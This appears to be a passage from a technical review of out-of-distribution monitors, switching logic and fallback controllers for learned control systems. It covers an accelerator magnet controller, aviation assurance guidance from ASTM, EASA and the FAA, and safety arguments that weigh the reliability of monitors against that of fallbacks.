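Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, propose switching a particle accelerator from a learned controller to a fallback method. The learned controller, trained by reinforcement learning, sets the strengths of 22 magnets that focus the beam. The fallback, extremum seeking, makes small changes to the settings, measures whether the beam improves and adjusts them accordingly. It needs no model of the accelerator, but it can be slow with 22 settings and may stop at a mediocre solution. To save time, it starts from the settings that the learned controller recommends.

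The monitor receives a beam profile of 16,000 numbers, which give the beam's width and slope in two directions at 4,000 points. A variational autoencoder trained on 680,000 simulated profiles compresses this to three numbers, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. The score is their squared Mahalanobis distance from the training data. If the training profiles form a standard Gaussian cloud, this is

$$d^2 = z_1^2+z_2^2+z_3^2 .$$

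When $d^2$ exceeds a threshold, extremum seeking takes over. A profile at $(1,1,1)$ scores 3, for example, and one at $(2,2,1)$ scores 9.

To test the score, Saxena and Scheinker moved one simulated magnet by up to a metre. The beam became irregular and the profiles drifted away from the training cloud. Distances were mostly around 2 to 4 for normal profiles and reached 5 or 6 for the largest shifts. It is unclear from the paper whether these distances are squared, which affects the false-alert rate. In a standard Gaussian cloud, 11% of normal profiles have a squared distance above 6, while almost none have an unsquared distance above 5.

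Saxena and Scheinker give no numerical threshold, detection rate or delay, and they leave tests of the complete switching system to future work. Their results show that the score can react to this fault, but not that switching improves the beam.

A dynamics check would fit this problem well. Moving the magnet changes how the beam responds to given settings, and the simulation already contains equations that predict the beam from those settings. The residual, or difference between the predicted and measured profiles, would directly test for this change. But none of the three systems uses a dynamics check to decide when to switch. The drone and the car use dynamics models only to plan their motion, so these experiments cannot show whether adding a residual would improve switching. The latent safety filter described earlier comes closer, because it switches in response to both disagreement and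 predicted failures.

### Operators and aviation guidance

ASTM allows a human operator to act as the recovery function in place of an automatic fallback, but the time budget still applies. If an operator needs three seconds to understand an alert and take over, a drone at 15 m/s travels 45 metres before the recovery begins. The flight-test monitor described earlier warns the pilot only a quarter of a second ahead, which leaves almost no time to react. Alerts to people therefore suit problems that develop slowly, such as a worn bearing, or situations where the machine has already slowed down or stopped. Showing the operator which signal caused the alert also helps, because an unfamiliar scene and an unexpected motion call for different checks.

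ASTM's practice is the most specific aviation guidance discussed here. It requires "assured" monitors, switches and recovery functions, meaning there is enough evidence that they are reliable. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these components need the same assurance level as the function they supervise, so if a failure of the learned controller could be catastrophic, the monitor must meet the strictest level. A monitor made of neural networks may be as hard to certify as the controller, which is a practical reason to use residuals from equations of motion and fixed limits.

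The practice also includes a form of dynamics check. Before the monitor uses data from an unassured source, another component tests whether independently measured variables agree with known models of behaviour. For example, it could compare a drone's change in position with its measured speed. This check mainly protects the monitor from bad data. ASTM leaves the trigger threshold to the designer, who derives it from the predefined bounds.

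European guidance is still developing. In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation to match the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, EASA opened this general framework to comments for three months and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation. *CoDANN II*, an earlier report by EASA and the company Daedalean, treats OOD detection and uncertainty estimation as parts of a neural network's safety assessment. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives developers only limited help in turning assumptions about operating conditions into requirements for a network. Without such requirements, it is hard to decide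 what a monitor should count as unfamiliar.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is also developing guidance, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports. The work covers model validation, human oversight and continued monitoring after deployment, and the FAA aims to adapt existing safety principles instead of replacing them.

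### Arguing that the monitor makes the system safer

Certification requires an argument that the monitor reduces risk. In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues outline such an argument for the claim that a system is unlikely enough to hit an obstacle. They break the claim into smaller claims that test results can support directly. They also look for "defeaters", facts that would undermine the argument, such as an incomplete description of the operating environment or tests that leave out rare situations. For an OOD monitor, the argument has to show that the unfamiliar inputs it detects are connected with danger, and that it detects them early enough for the system to reach a safe state.

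Eilers and colleagues use the example of an agent on a 10-by-10 grid with one obstacle of an unknown kind. An ensemble of agents votes on the next move, and disagreement counts as uncertainty. But the agents also disagree where two routes are equally good, so they subtract the uncertainty that the same position would have with a familiar obstacle in place of the unknown one.

| Monitor | Missed hazards | False alerts |
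|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | – |
| Ensemble vote | 0.39% | 11.5% |
| Corrected vote | 0.25% | 11.2% |

If the safety target were 0.3%, only the corrected monitor would meet it. However, the correction depends on knowing which object is unfamiliar, which is part of what the monitor has to detect. The calculation also assumes a perfect fallback, in which the agent always avoids the obstacle after an alert.

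### When the fallback is unfit as well

The conditions that defeat a learned controller may also defeat its fallback. Ice reduces the lift of a drone's rotors whichever program commands them, and a fallback tuned for four healthy rotors may not be able to hover with a cracked one. In Ward and colleagues' caves, the safety controller's success rate dropped from 93% in the tunnels to 86% in the chamber. If the monitor detects a share $d$ of dangerous situations in time and the fallback handles a share $b$ of those, the share that ends in harm is

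$$1-d\,b .$$

With $d = 0.95$ and $b = 0.90$, this is 14.5%. A perfect monitor would only reduce it to 10%, so beyond some point it is better to improve the fallback than the monitor.

In the method Nagarajan and colleagues describe, designers check that every operating condition has at least one monitor that can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, they add it or prohibit operation in that condition. The method covers only conditions that someone has thought of, such as strong wind or a failed motor, whereas an OOD monitor is supposed to catch unforeseen ones.

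A fallback that makes fewer assumptions is less exposed to this problem. SODA-MPC's fallback assumes only a maximum speed for the pedestrian and doesn't need to predict where they will go. But someone on an electric scooter at 7 m/s would still leave the region it avoids. Extremum seeking needs only a measurement of beam quality, but the accelerator has to tolerate poor settings during the search.

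Keeping uncertainty and the residual as separate signals also helps the system choose a fallback, even where combining them does not improve detection. If the drone is in an unfamiliar place but still moves as predicted, a fallback that relies on the equations of motion is probably safe. If the place is familiar but the residual is large, those equations may be wrong, and the drone needs a response that tolerates changed dynamics, such as a slow descent with small commands. When both signals are high, the best response may be to slow down, if the drone still can.
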